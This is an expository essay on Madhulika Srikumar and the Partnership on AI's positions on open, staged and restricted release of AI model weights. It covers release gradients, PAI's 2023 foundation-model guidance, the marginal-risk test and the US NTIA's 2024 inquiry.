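# Madhulika Srikumar on open and closed release of AI models

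## Release options, and where Srikumar's position began in 2021

Madhulika Srikumar treats the openness of an AI model as a matter of degree, ranging from secrecy to full publication. In her view, developers can release most models openly but should release the most capable ones in stages. The first stage is restricted access, where people use a model through an interface its provider controls, without getting a copy.

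Srikumar is a lawyer by training, with an LL.M. from Harvard Law School. She works at the Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit that brings companies, academics, civil society groups and media organisations together to agree on good practice. In 2021 she was program lead in PAI's Safety-Critical AI initiative, according to *Responsible AI Research with Madhulika Srikumar*, an episode of the Machine Ethics podcast (Byford and Srikumar, 2021). By October 2023, when PAI announced its guidance on deploying foundation models (large models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks), her title was Lead for AI Safety (Partnership on AI, 2023). She is now Head of AI Safety, according to PAI's staff list, *Our Team*. Before PAI she held fellowships at New America in Washington and the Observer Research Foundation in New Delhi. She also sits on the advisory board of the Centre for the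 Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. There, according to CSER's *Madhulika Srikumar*, she studies whether safety and equity conflict when the majority world seeks access to large-scale computing power.

Most of the evidence for Srikumar's position is institutional, and PAI published much of it under its own name. PAI's board includes people from Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and the American Civil Liberties Union. Some of those companies have made very different choices about release, so a PAI text on the subject is probably closer to what they can all accept than to what any one author would write alone.

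### What a developer can release

A trained model is, for practical purposes, a file of numbers called weights, which are learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and modify it. People usually modify a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further, and this can strengthen its safeguards or remove them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code.

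In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman set out the release options as a scale with six levels of access. She worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, and examined generative systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | See only what the developer chooses to show | DeepMind's Gopher |
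| Staged | Use a smaller or more limited version first, and more later | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Enter requests and read or view the results on the developer's service | Midjourney |
| Application programming interface (API) | Connect their own software to the model, and sometimes fine-tune it at a distance | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and modify the weights, without all the other components | Meta's OPT-175B |
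| Fully open | Also inspect and reuse the data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

Staged release differs from the other five options in this list because it is a schedule, while they are states. GPT-2 was initially released in stages, and people can now download it. Developers decide separately who gets access. They can limit an interface to approved customers or send weights only to named researchers, though Solaiman considers the latter unreliable because researchers in the same circles share files. More open systems are generally easier for outsiders to audit and study but harder for developers to control.

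### Why nobody can recall the weights

The step from an interface to a download is the only one a developer cannot reverse. Toby Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, explained that a developer cannot revoke a file once it has shared it, even if the model turns out to be more dangerous than anyone forecast. The danger can also grow after release, as complementary technologies appear or more people try to misuse the model, and recipients pass files on. Offering a model through a hosted service first can delay its spread only briefly. Solaiman reports that the weights of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, leaked 12 days after the company offered it through a hosted service and before it had released them.

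Users can also undo a model's safeguards once its weights are public. Shevlane imagines a developer that builds a model to a high standard of safety, deliberately leaving out some capability, and then publishes everything. A user can retrain the model until it learns the missing capability, or use the training code to repeat the whole training without the penalty for unsafe behaviour.

In his view, publishing only part of a system does not solve this, because a user who knows enough to do the beneficial things also knows enough to do the harmful ones. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Some users could not get the model to produce any text, while others found substitute code online and had the full chatbot.

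Shevlane calls the alternative "structured access." The developer lets people use the model but withholds the information they would need to copy or alter it. This requires controls on who may use the model, for what purposes, and with which features, as well as controls that stop users from getting around those limits by modifying or reproducing the model. He compares it to a laboratory that screens each order for DNA before printing it. His early example in AI was GPT-3, which approved users reached through OpenAI's interface, so OpenAI could limit what they did with it. Shevlane notes that OpenAI had commercial reasons for this arrangement and also feared mass-produced disinformation.

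An obvious objection to structured access is that it leaves the decisions with a few companies. Shevlane answers that developers could hand decisions about access to other bodies, or that governments could regulate them. But Solaiman argues that whoever controls access still makes the critical decisions, which adds to the concentration of power. She also argues that an attacker can sometimes exploit a model just by sending it queries.

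Open release also lets researchers examine a model far more thoroughly than they can through a hosted interface. People outside a handful of large, mostly Western companies can more easily find out how the model treats groups its makers did not think about, and can more easily build on it for their own purposes. But the largest models need hardware that few people have, so the right to download them may be of little use to everyone else.

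### GPT-2 and the first staged release

The argument over release became public in 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four versions over nine months, from smallest to largest. In the meantime, it studied possible harms, both on its own and with outside partners. Staging the release broke with custom, since AI researchers routinely put their code and trained models online. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, explains that they do this because other scientists need the code and models to check a result, and because the best description of a model is the model itself.

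Shevlane based the thesis on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, and his account of GPT-2 stresses how far a staged release depends on coordination. Other people were working on the same problem, including an undergraduate who set out to reproduce GPT-2, and the model was eventually replicated in full. Staging therefore protects the public only until someone else can build and publish the version the developer is holding back, and its value depends on what people do in the meantime.

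*Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, a Partnership on AI (PAI) project page with resources for researchers, describes staged, delayed and limited release as ways to make misuse harder and gain time to prepare, with no guarantee of preventing misuse permanently. In one of its scenarios, an organisation delays a release to work on safeguards, and a competitor uses the delay to launch a similar system without any. The page also calls openness "a spectrum" and lists an interface with limits on use as one possible form of release. It names no author, and it refers to a 2020 rule as recent, so this part of the text probably predates both Shevlane's chapter and Solaiman's scale. The page is evidence of what PAI thought and of the ideas Srikumar found there, but not of her own words.

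### PAI's white paper of May 2021

After two years of meetings with researchers, companies and other groups, the Partnership on AI published its advice in a white paper, *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It made six recommendations to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals, most of them for more disclosure. It recommends that authors state what their work contributes, what consequences it might have and how much computing power it used. They should reflect on those consequences in proportion to the advance, concentrating on what their own paper newly makes possible and citing other work for risks the whole field shares.

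Withholding comes up mainly in the last recommendation. PAI proposed that conferences and journals review risks separately from ordinary peer review, because judging whether a paper is sound and judging what people might do with it take different expertise. When reviewers flag a paper as a significant risk but it otherwise deserves acceptance, the panel should look for a way to publish it in some form, such as by redacting parts of it, staging its release, or restricting the code to vetted individuals. PAI warned panels against relying only on the risks that authors listed, since authors would then learn to leave risks out.

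PAI held that for most research, the responsible course is to publish as widely as possible, so that society gets the benefits and others can uncover, study and reduce any harms. Redaction and staged release "arguably go against scientific norms of openness", and PAI wanted them only in rare cases where the risks outweigh the benefits of open publication. It also worried that its proposals might press researchers to pursue only work with an obvious social benefit, although much that society now enjoys came from research with no obvious benefit at the time. Reviewers might misjudge harmless papers and reject them. It is also hard to tell whether a company is withholding data or code for safety or to protect valuable property.

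The white paper's weak point is the word "rare", for which PAI set no threshold. PAI offered a partial list of features that might call for more scrutiny, such as techniques that make an activity vastly more scalable and research that enables the impersonation of humans, but it conceded that the AI community had not agreed on what counts as risky research. Two people could therefore accept the white paper and still disagree about almost any particular case.

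Redaction and vetted sharing also have difficulties, since readers can fill gaps and recipients can pass code on. Shevlane, who gave feedback on the white paper, described these difficulties a few months later. In his chapter, he proposed shifting the debate from which information to conceal to how developers should structure access to the technology.

The white paper is about research, and its support for publishing most research widely does not imply that anyone should be able to download most models. PAI wrote that in AI there is often "no clear line" between disseminating research and deploying a product, and that putting a trained model online can be both at once. It asked what safety protocols, standards and regulation deployment would need, and pointed to aviation as an industry that has them. It left that work for later, and took it up in its 2023 guidance for companies that release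 foundation models.

### Srikumar's part in it

According to the white paper's acknowledgments, Rosie Campbell, then Srikumar's colleague, "led the project and writing", Srikumar "provided feedback", and Hudson Hongo was the editor. The acknowledgments don't describe Srikumar's feedback, so the paper shows the position she started from at PAI but not which parts of the paper she shaped.

Srikumar helped publicize the white paper. In *Publication Norms in Responsible AI (#2)*, Srikumar and Campbell (2021) invited researchers at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, to an informal session on the practical difficulties of writing about the social impact of their work. In August she discussed the white paper on two podcasts within a week, in *Responsibility, Risk, and Publishing* (2021) and on Machine Ethics. The topics that Byford and Srikumar listed for the Machine Ethics conversation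 include OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, unintended consequences, "promoting scientific openness" and ethical reflection in proportion to a paper's contribution. These topics follow the white paper closely, but the list does not show what she argued about any of them, including GPT-2.

*Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, 2022), a comment published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in December 2022, took up the white paper's proposals for ethics review. Srikumar is the first of its eleven authors and the contact for correspondence. The others include Campbell, by then at OpenAI, and Joelle Pineau of Meta's AI research group.

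They asked for more research on how ethics review affects researchers' behaviour, more experiments with different kinds of review, and forums where the field could debate the results. The existing evidence was not encouraging. When the conference NeurIPS required a statement of broader impact with every paper in 2020, most researchers in one survey spent less than two hours on it. They suggested that conferences might begin with voluntary review, which would let researchers get used to it and give them less reason to game it.

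The article adds very little on openness. Srikumar and colleagues, citing the white paper, report a fear among researchers that ethics review "could restrict open scientific inquiry", but they neither endorse the fear nor answer it. They do not discuss model weights or staged release. They do favor trying out safeguards under uncertainty, measuring their effects and revising them.

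## PAI's 2023 guidance: staged access for the most capable models

On 24 October 2023, about a week before Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety, the Partnership on AI published its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. The guidance is voluntary and is for model providers, the organisations that train foundation models for others to build on. In the 2021 white paper, PAI had wanted researchers to withhold work only in rare cases, but did not specify them. In the guidance, it sorted models into categories and advised providers on each, including when to hold back the weights.

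Srikumar had a much larger role in this document than in the white paper. PAI calls the guidance "a collaborative effort led by Madhulika Srikumar." The work began in 2022 with meetings of PAI's steering committee on safety-critical AI, and more than 40 institutions took part. The working group included members from Meta, which was publishing the weights of its Llama models, and from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were keeping their best models closed. PAI cautions against reading the text as the view of any individual contributor, presumably including Srikumar.

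### How a provider gets its advice

A provider starts by choosing one of three capability levels on PAI's website:

- Specialized narrow purpose models do one well-defined task and have less potential for harm, such as models that generate music.
- Advanced narrow and general purpose models include chatbots, image generators and some scientific models. PAI's examples in 2023 included GPT-4 and Llama.
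- Paradigm-shifting or frontier models are general-purpose models that "significantly advance capabilities" compared with the current state of the art.

A provider that can't decide between two levels should choose the higher one. It then chooses restricted access or one of three other release types. "Open access" gives the public at least the weights. "Closed development" keeps the model inside the organisation, apart from limited outside testing. A "research release" shares a demonstration or an experimental model that would need much more work before commercial use. A provider planning a phased rollout selects its current stage and returns to the website before the next one.

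The advice comes from 22 guidelines, which run from early research to the period after release. They cover safety testing, documentation, incident reports and the pay of workers who label data. Most include both minimum practices and more ambitious ones. The Partnership on AI designed the guidance so that more guidelines apply as models become more capable and more widely available. Five apply to an advanced model in closed development, 19 to the same model behind a restricted interface, and all 22 to a frontier model with restricted access.

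Two of the three additions for frontier models are about staging. Before development starts, the provider should publish a "pre-systems card" that sets out how it plans to test the model and manage its risks. It should then practise "responsible iteration", which means forecasting what the model will be able to do, starting with a smaller version, fixing problems found in testing, and trying the model in limited settings before deploying it fully. PAI conceded that this was "an emerging and less-explored guardrail." The third addition is about measuring severe risks to the labour market.

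A provider that selects a frontier model and open access gets two short paragraphs instead of guidelines. The blogger Tim Boucher, who tried this combination, summarised the advice as "don't do that." PAI recommends that providers "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" until they have confidence in their risk management, and says open access "may become viable if adequate safeguards are demonstrated."

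### What makes a model "frontier"

Since so much depends on the frontier category, PAI gave providers four questions for deciding whether a model belongs in it:

- Does the model enable significantly more advanced capabilities than the current state of the art?
- Does it use parameters or computing resources that greatly exceed current standards?
- Does it show evidence of self-learning capabilities beyond those of current AI?
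- Does the provider let it execute commands or act directly in the real world, through the interfaces or applications it releases?

In the 2023 wording, any one "yes" is enough.

In an invented example, a provider wants to publish the weights of two chatbots. Model A matches the best existing models, and model B clearly surpasses them. The provider trained both with an ordinary amount of computing power and is not releasing any software that would let them act on their own.

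| PAI's question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities significantly beyond the current best? | No | Yes |
| Far more parameters or computing power than usual? | No | No |
| Self-learning beyond current AI? | No | No |
| Released with a way to act in the real world? | No | No |
| Resulting category | Advanced | Frontier |

The provider can publish model A's weights and still follow the guidance. In its later open-access checklist for such models, *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), PAI says the provider should test the model's safeguards before release. This can include fine-tuning a copy to behave as badly as possible, because other people will be able to do the same. The provider can also let outside researchers test the model under controlled conditions and publish a licence that bans harmful uses, although PAI admits that such a licence is hard to enforce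 once people share the weights.

PAI advises the provider of model B to follow all 22 guidelines, try the model in a limited setting, and then offer it through an interface where the provider can monitor use. The provider should consider publishing the weights only after these steps.

Model A would count as a frontier model if its provider released it with an agent, which is software that lets the model carry out tasks on a computer. The answer to the question about acting in the real world would then be "yes," even though model A would be no more capable than its rivals. Few chatbots could do much of this work in 2023, but developers now build many of their models for it.

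Model A would also count as frontier under the definition the British government used for its summit. That definition, in *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, included models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. PAI's main definition is narrower and covers only models that surpass the current best.

### The argument for starting with restricted access

The guidance gives a brief reason for its advice on model B, which is that nobody has yet tested such models enough in use to be certain of the risks of misuse or the effects on society. The Partnership on AI (2024) made a fuller argument the next spring, in its response to a US government inquiry. The response drew on *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Anderljung and Barnhart had also been in the working group for the guidance.

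The argument starts from the claim that dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly. Testing before release reduces this problem but can't remove it. In *AI governance challenges part 1*, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, points out that tests can provide evidence that a model has a capability, but different wording or a new setting may bring out behaviour the testers never saw. A clean test result is therefore weak evidence that a capability is absent, and the provider's list of dangers is probably incomplete at release.

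Misuse is also difficult to prevent after release. Users find ways around the safeguards on hosted models too, but a provider that controls the interface can at least respond. PAI's guidelines for restricted access include checking users' identities, limiting how many requests they send, filtering content, and suspending or retiring the model, all of which depend on the provider running the model. PAI notes that once the weights are public, the original developer effectively cannot decommission the systems that others build with them.

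Finally, capabilities are hard to contain once they begin to spread. As Shevlane had explained, a developer cannot revoke a file it has shared, even if it later discovers a serious danger. Such a discovery is most likely with a model that goes beyond anything people have used before, so it makes sense to start with the option the provider can reverse.

I find no serious gap in this reasoning as an argument about where to start.

 

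PAI's 2023 guidance supports restricted access as a first stage but doesn't settle how long that stage should last. The case for staging also depends on how well a provider can test and protect a model by other means. *Staged release*, a forum post about closed models, argues that staging would be unnecessary for a company that found every dangerous capability in testing and reliably blocked misuse. Its author doubted that any company was doing all of this very well. On this view, staging protects against the effects of poor testing, so it matters most for providers that test poorly, and they are the least likely to notice that they need it.

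### Srikumar's statement

In the Partnership on AI's press release announcing the guidance, Srikumar said it helps providers keep society safe while meeting the need for a variety of models, "through both open and restricted release approaches." Her reasons for wanting that variety were user choice, innovation and scientific advancement. She also said the field needed adaptable frameworks because there were "unanswered questions" about how companies would make money from these models and what effects the models would have.

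Here, in her own words, she publicly treated both kinds of release as legitimate, rather than presenting restricted access as the safe choice and open access as a concession. But she was describing a framework on behalf of her employer and did not mention frontier models or weights, so we can't tell from the statement whether she would have drawn the line where PAI did. She led the work, so she probably found the advice on frontier models acceptable, but it was a group consensus, and she may have preferred a stricter or looser rule.

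Companies with different release policies could support the guidance. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice president for AI research and vice-chair of PAI's board, praised it as a framework for building and deploying models "through an open approach," and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, praised its depth and scope. Companies may have found the advice on frontier models easier to accept because it set no date or test for moving to open release.

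### A moving definition and a missing threshold

A model can leave PAI's frontier category without becoming any safer. Suppose that a year after model B's launch, a competitor offers a much better model C through an interface. Model B no longer advances the state of the art, so if its provider answers the four questions again, it now counts as "advanced." The provider can then publish the weights under the ordinary guidelines, even though model B can still do everything that worried people a year earlier.

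PAI compares each new model with the best models of any kind, so progress in closed models can move an older model out of the frontier category even when nobody has published anything like it. PAI could reply that holding back model B achieves little once similar models are available, which is close to the test of added risk it later recommended to the US government. That reply works if people can already download something as capable as model B, but in this example they can't, because model C is closed.

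Many companies use fixed thresholds instead. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of companies including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. These policies commonly identify specific capabilities that would pose a severe risk and require new protections. A model that crosses such a threshold stays above it even if its competitors improve. But fixed thresholds are harder to write, because someone has to decide which capabilities are dangerous and how to test for them. PAI's relative definition avoids that work and doesn't become obsolete when models improve.

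The guidance also sets no measurable threshold for when a provider may publish a frontier model's weights. PAI wrote that open access may become viable "as practices and norms mature" and once providers demonstrate adequate safeguards, but it did not say what would count as adequate or who would decide. In its 2024 response to the US government, PAI instead said that providers should not release frontier models openly without first probing for risks and assessing how well their mitigations work. A provider could claim to have met that condition even if the results were discouraging.

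Restricted access is also a limited test of whether safeguards will hold after open release. A year of hosted use can teach a provider a lot about what a model can do and how people try to misuse it. It can also show that the provider's filters and monitoring work, but those protections disappear when someone downloads the weights. Testing whether the model's built-in safeguards survive deliberate fine-tuning would provide more relevant evidence. PAI recommends that kind of test for less capable open models and could have built a standard for frontier models on it, but did not.

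### The checklists of November 2024

PAI returned to the guidance a year later in *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines*, a post addressed to European policymakers. The post presented checklists for three situations that PAI thought needed different approaches. The first covers frontier models with restricted access. The second covers frontier models in closed deployment, where a company builds a model into its own products without releasing it. The third covers advanced and general-purpose models with open access, and lists duties for hosting services and application developers as well as the original provider.

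None of the checklists covers a frontier model with open weights. This is consistent with the 2023 advice, in which PAI told providers not to start with open release of such models. But the checklists add nothing to the original two paragraphs about what a provider must show before publishing the weights of a frontier model it has already offered through an interface for a year.

PAI changed how it decides which models count as frontier. A model now "could be considered" frontier if it meets "at least some" of the four criteria, whereas in 2023 any one was enough. Model B, which meets only one, is therefore a less certain case. PAI also added "agentic AI" to the criterion about acting in the real world, making it clearer that the criterion covers models that carry out tasks for their users.

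The best defence of these gaps is that nobody knew enough in 2023 to fill them. PAI said that basic practices for incident reports and pre-systems cards were still emerging, and that outside auditing remained an open challenge. A precise threshold might have been arbitrary, and providers might have treated it as permission to release anything below it. PAI also intended from the start to revise the guidance. It took public comments until January 2024, published more advice on open models that July, and told European policymakers to expect to revise their own rules. This defence explains the vague wording of 2023 well, but it is less convincing for November 2024, when PAI revised its advice on open models and on frontier models but added nothing about models that are both.

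### Staged access in 2026

In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations proposed a way to fill in the missing steps. Like PAI, they want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. In their tiered system, most models could still be open. For a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but would be valuable to science, the developer could let only verified researchers download the weights, much as the UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a controlled sandbox without getting the weights.

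Özcan and colleagues would also take part of the release decision away from the developer. Government AI safety institutes would develop risk thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. Developers could support a release with a safety case, a structured argument that links specific claims about a model's safety to evidence. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may become too capable for any safe form of open release.

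This is more concrete than PAI's advice but still lacks thresholds. Sending weights to verified researchers also has the weakness Solaiman identified, since recipients can share the files. The case for common standards is stronger. Özcan and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic flagged a potentially high risk that its closed model Opus 4 could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure the same risks, so R1 was not necessarily as dangerous, but no shared test existed to settle the question.

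The time available for staging is also short. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. Epoch AI's more recent estimate is 3 to 7 months, according to *5 ways AI models are getting too risky*, an unsigned news summary. If the newer figure is about right, a provider that withholds a model like B can expect someone else to publish comparable weights within months. That is enough time to find some of the model's dangers and prepare for them, but probably too little for the field to develop the mature practices PAI wanted first.

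Meta's releases in 2026 roughly follow the order that PAI recommended, whether or not PAI influenced them. In April, Meta launched Muse Spark through its own website and app (*Introducing Muse Spark*). Muse Spark was the company's first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. In August, Meta promised to open the weights of version 1.2, as Ars Technica reported in *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It published them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms the version.

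In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta wrote that it had given the model additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks, and that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's safety framework. Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Kitson (2026), citing Bloomberg in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance.

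Safety only partly explains these choices. Wang also mentioned performance, and Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) suggests that Meta's return to open models may be an attempt to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta itself set the thresholds and judged whether the model met them. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would open that model's weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

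PAI's four questions leave it unclear whether Muse Spark Open counts as a frontier model. Meta already had a more advanced model when it published the weights, so Muse Spark Open did not advance the state of the art. But Meta built it for agentic work, and under the 2023 wording, releasing it with tools that let it act would be enough to make it a frontier model. PAI would then have advised Meta to withhold the weights until it had demonstrated adequate safeguards, and Meta could have replied that it had just demonstrated them.

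## PAI's advice to governments: restrict open models only for added risk

Companies could ignore PAI's 2023 guidance, but in early 2024 the US government began to ask whether it should control the release of weights by law. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had told the Commerce Department to consult the public about powerful models whose weights anyone can download, and then report to him. An agency within the department, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), ran the consultation and published its questions that February in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

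The order covered models that have at least tens of billions of weights and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. NTIA asked how the risks of publishing such weights compare with the risks of closed models and of other software. It also asked how long open models take to match closed ones, and what voluntary or mandatory rules might reduce the risks while keeping the benefits. By early April, NTIA (2024) had received 332 written comments.

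PAI sent one of them in late March. It names no author and lists a staff member other than Srikumar as the contact. It draws heavily on the guidance she led and spoke for, so it is good evidence of what PAI wanted from governments, but it doesn't establish her personal view.

### What PAI asked for

The Partnership on AI (PAI) held that every foundation model, open or closed, needs safeguards proportionate to its risk, which depends on what the model can do and how its provider releases it. PAI therefore thought governments should set special rules for open models only where publishing the weights creates a risk that closed models don't have, or worsens a risk that both share.

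It made four recommendations to NTIA:

- Consult civil society, academics and companies, and give them equal opportunity to contribute.
- Promote voluntary frameworks for managing risk, such as PAI's own guidance, among providers of open and closed models.
- Recommend restrictions on foundation models of either kind only where the best available evidence shows that they are necessary and proportionate.
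- Recommend special restrictions on open models only where they meet the same standard and address a risk that comes from the wide availability of the weights.

PAI was promoting its own product in the second recommendation, though it added that it had not designed the guidance to replace regulation.

PAI said open release may raise the added risk because nobody can reverse it and the provider can't easily monitor or moderate how people use the model afterwards. PAI thought both features matter most for frontier models. It also cited one of its case studies, on the use of open models around elections. Safeguards that rely on well-meaning users do little to stop malicious ones, but PAI considered them worth having because they slow the spread of harmful fake media.

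PAI also endorsed an open letter to the Secretary of Commerce, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). Two of PAI's partners, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, led the letter, and Mozilla (2024) counted nearly 50 signatories. They asked the government to support the benefits of open models, base policy on clear evidence of the risks these models add, and choose narrow remedies for those risks. They conceded that openness can sometimes make risks worse, but warned that broad export controls on weights, which the Commerce Department was reportedly considering, could hurt small firms, be impractical and violate the constitutional protection of speech. They preferred that the government enforce existing law against particular harms, such as civil rights violations.

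### How the marginal-risk test works

PAI and the letter's signatories both relied on *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers from Princeton, Stanford and other institutions. The paper defined marginal risk as the extra risk that open models pose to society, compared with closed models or existing technology such as web search. An open chatbot that gives accurate facts about a dangerous virus adds little risk if anyone can find the same facts on Wikipedia.

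Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing one kind of misuse at a time and applied them to fake sexual images of real people made without their consent.

| Step | What they found for faked sexual images |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individuals and online groups make images of public figures and of people they know |
| Existing risk, without open models | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping software, and one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images of women |
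| Existing defences | Platforms can remove images, and a non-profit coordinates removals, but the software is widespread |
| Evidence of added risk | People can fine-tune an open model to depict a specific person, and non-experts can then use it; several real cases have caused harm |
| Ease of new defences | Nobody can withdraw models that run on a phone, but authorities can act against versions made for this purpose and against the images |
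| Uncertainty and assumptions | People will go on misusing the models already released, and may move to encrypted or anonymous services |

They concluded that open models add considerable risk here. Developers of closed image generators can enforce limits on such requests, while users of open models can easily remove those limits. The steps also help a government choose a remedy. Restricting new models would do little about the ones people already have, so it would do better to pursue the specially adapted models and the people who distribute the images.

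The same steps led to the opposite result for another kind of misuse, the automated search for software flaws. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new models too. They assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Models have since become far better at finding such flaws, so their judgement is a poor guide to today's models.

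Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left steps incomplete. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't by itself show that open models increase the risk.

The test is a sensible way to avoid blaming open models for things people could do anyway. But its result depends on the baseline, and every open release changes the baseline for the next one. Suppose developers publish ten models, one after another, each slightly more dangerous than the last. Each may pass when compared with its predecessor, even if the tenth is far more dangerous than anything available before the first. An assessor can avoid this by also comparing the tenth model with what was available before the series began, but PAI's recommendations don't require that.

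### Caution for developers, evidence for governments

PAI's advice to governments seems to conflict with its advice to developers. PAI would tell the provider of model B, the chatbot in the earlier example that clearly surpasses its rivals, to keep the weights back at first. But if the government then proposed to prohibit the release, PAI would ask for evidence that publishing the weights adds a risk.

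These positions can be consistent, because a mistaken restriction does much more harm when a government imposes it. If the provider of model B waits six months and finds nothing wrong, it can publish the weights then, having lost only six months of open use. Since it can't undo a release, a modest suspicion is enough to justify waiting. A law would apply to every model that met its definition, including harmless ones and ones whose providers had already tested them well. It would also take longer to correct, and small developers might struggle to pay for a licence. It is therefore reasonable to ask for more evidence before passing such a law.

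However, this defence is stronger when the proposed restriction is a permanent ban than when it is a short compulsory delay. A law could require providers of frontier models to do roughly what PAI recommends, offering the model through an interface first and publishing the weights after testing. PAI did not discuss that option in its submission. The delay would be about as long as it is for providers who follow the voluntary guidance. The main difference is that a law would also bind providers who don't follow it, and just one of them could put dangerous weights into circulation permanently.

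The test PAI gave governments also leaves out one of PAI's own main reasons for caution with frontier models, which is that they may have dangers nobody has thought of. PAI called these "unknown unknowns," and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not account for them.

PAI might answer that its advice to developers already passes the test. It wrote that special safety guidance for open models, like special restrictions, is warranted only when those models present greater or different risks, and that its own guidance was consistent with this. If so, the facts that release is irreversible and monitoring is weak are enough to show that an open frontier model adds risk. But a government could then cite the same two facts to justify a restriction, and PAI did not say whether they would be enough to justify one.

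PAI's wording allows several answers. In the summary, PAI asked for restrictions to be necessary "on the best available evidence," which could include expert judgement about an unreleased model. Later, it wanted governments to act only when the need was "demonstrated," which is stricter. Elsewhere, it required only evidence that open models "may pose" additional risks. The "may pose" standard would probably allow a restriction on model B, but the "demonstrated" standard probably would not. This ambiguity is a more serious weakness than the apparent conflict between caution and law, since most disputes about frontier models will involve suspicion without proof.

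### What NTIA decided

Other organisations gave NTIA simpler answers. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended better forecasting of when highly capable AI might arrive, and asked the government to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The Center for Data Innovation opposed restrictions on open models. Drawing on earlier disputes over encryption, it argued that restrictions would slow innovation, weaken competition and make the United States less competitive without reducing the risk.

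PAI partly agreed with both. Like the Center for AI Policy, it thought the most capable models needed extra care before anyone published their weights, but it addressed that advice to providers. Like the Center for Data Innovation, it wanted evidence before new rules, but it accepted that the evidence might justify them. PAI signed the same open letter as the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which published the Center for Data Innovation's comment and opposed restrictions outright. The letter was broad enough for both to sign, even though PAI advised developers to withhold some weights.

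The government answered in July 2024 with NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government impose no restrictions for the time being, collect evidence about models and their uses, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and be ready to act if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. Possible actions included limits on access to weights and other measures, such as controls on dangerous materials.

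NTIA quoted PAI's submission at least twice, on how hard it is to reverse a release and to monitor a model afterwards, and on the need to focus on marginal risk. This is evidence that NTIA read the submission, but hardly evidence that PAI changed NTIA's position, since PAI was one of 17 commenters quoted on marginal risk, along with Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla.

NTIA also used a stricter version of the test. To count as marginal, a risk had to be greater than the risk from closed models, from other technologies and smaller AI models, and from weights that people could already download. That excluded much of the risk from faked sexual images, because people often make them with models well below the size NTIA was studying. The clearest example of added risk in the research PAI cited therefore came from models that were neither frontier models under PAI's guidance nor the main subject of NTIA's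 inquiry.

In an appendix, NTIA gave an example of how thresholds might work. Officials would ask how much training a person needs to build a weapon with a model's help, and how easily that person can get the materials. If someone with a specialised master's degree could build one with materials from a supplier under no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. NTIA offered this only as a template, but it is more specific than anything PAI proposed for deciding when a risk is high enough to justify restrictions.

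The difficulty, which NTIA recognised, is that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone has released a model with the dangerous capability. NTIA proposed studying the best closed models as a warning of what open models would soon be able to do. It called the time between the two the "policymaking runway." The Center for AI Policy, in its comment, had estimated that time at about a year and a half. If the more recent estimate of three to seven months is right, the government would have to discover a danger, agree on a response and put it into force before the next few open releases. NTIA admitted that in 2024 the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

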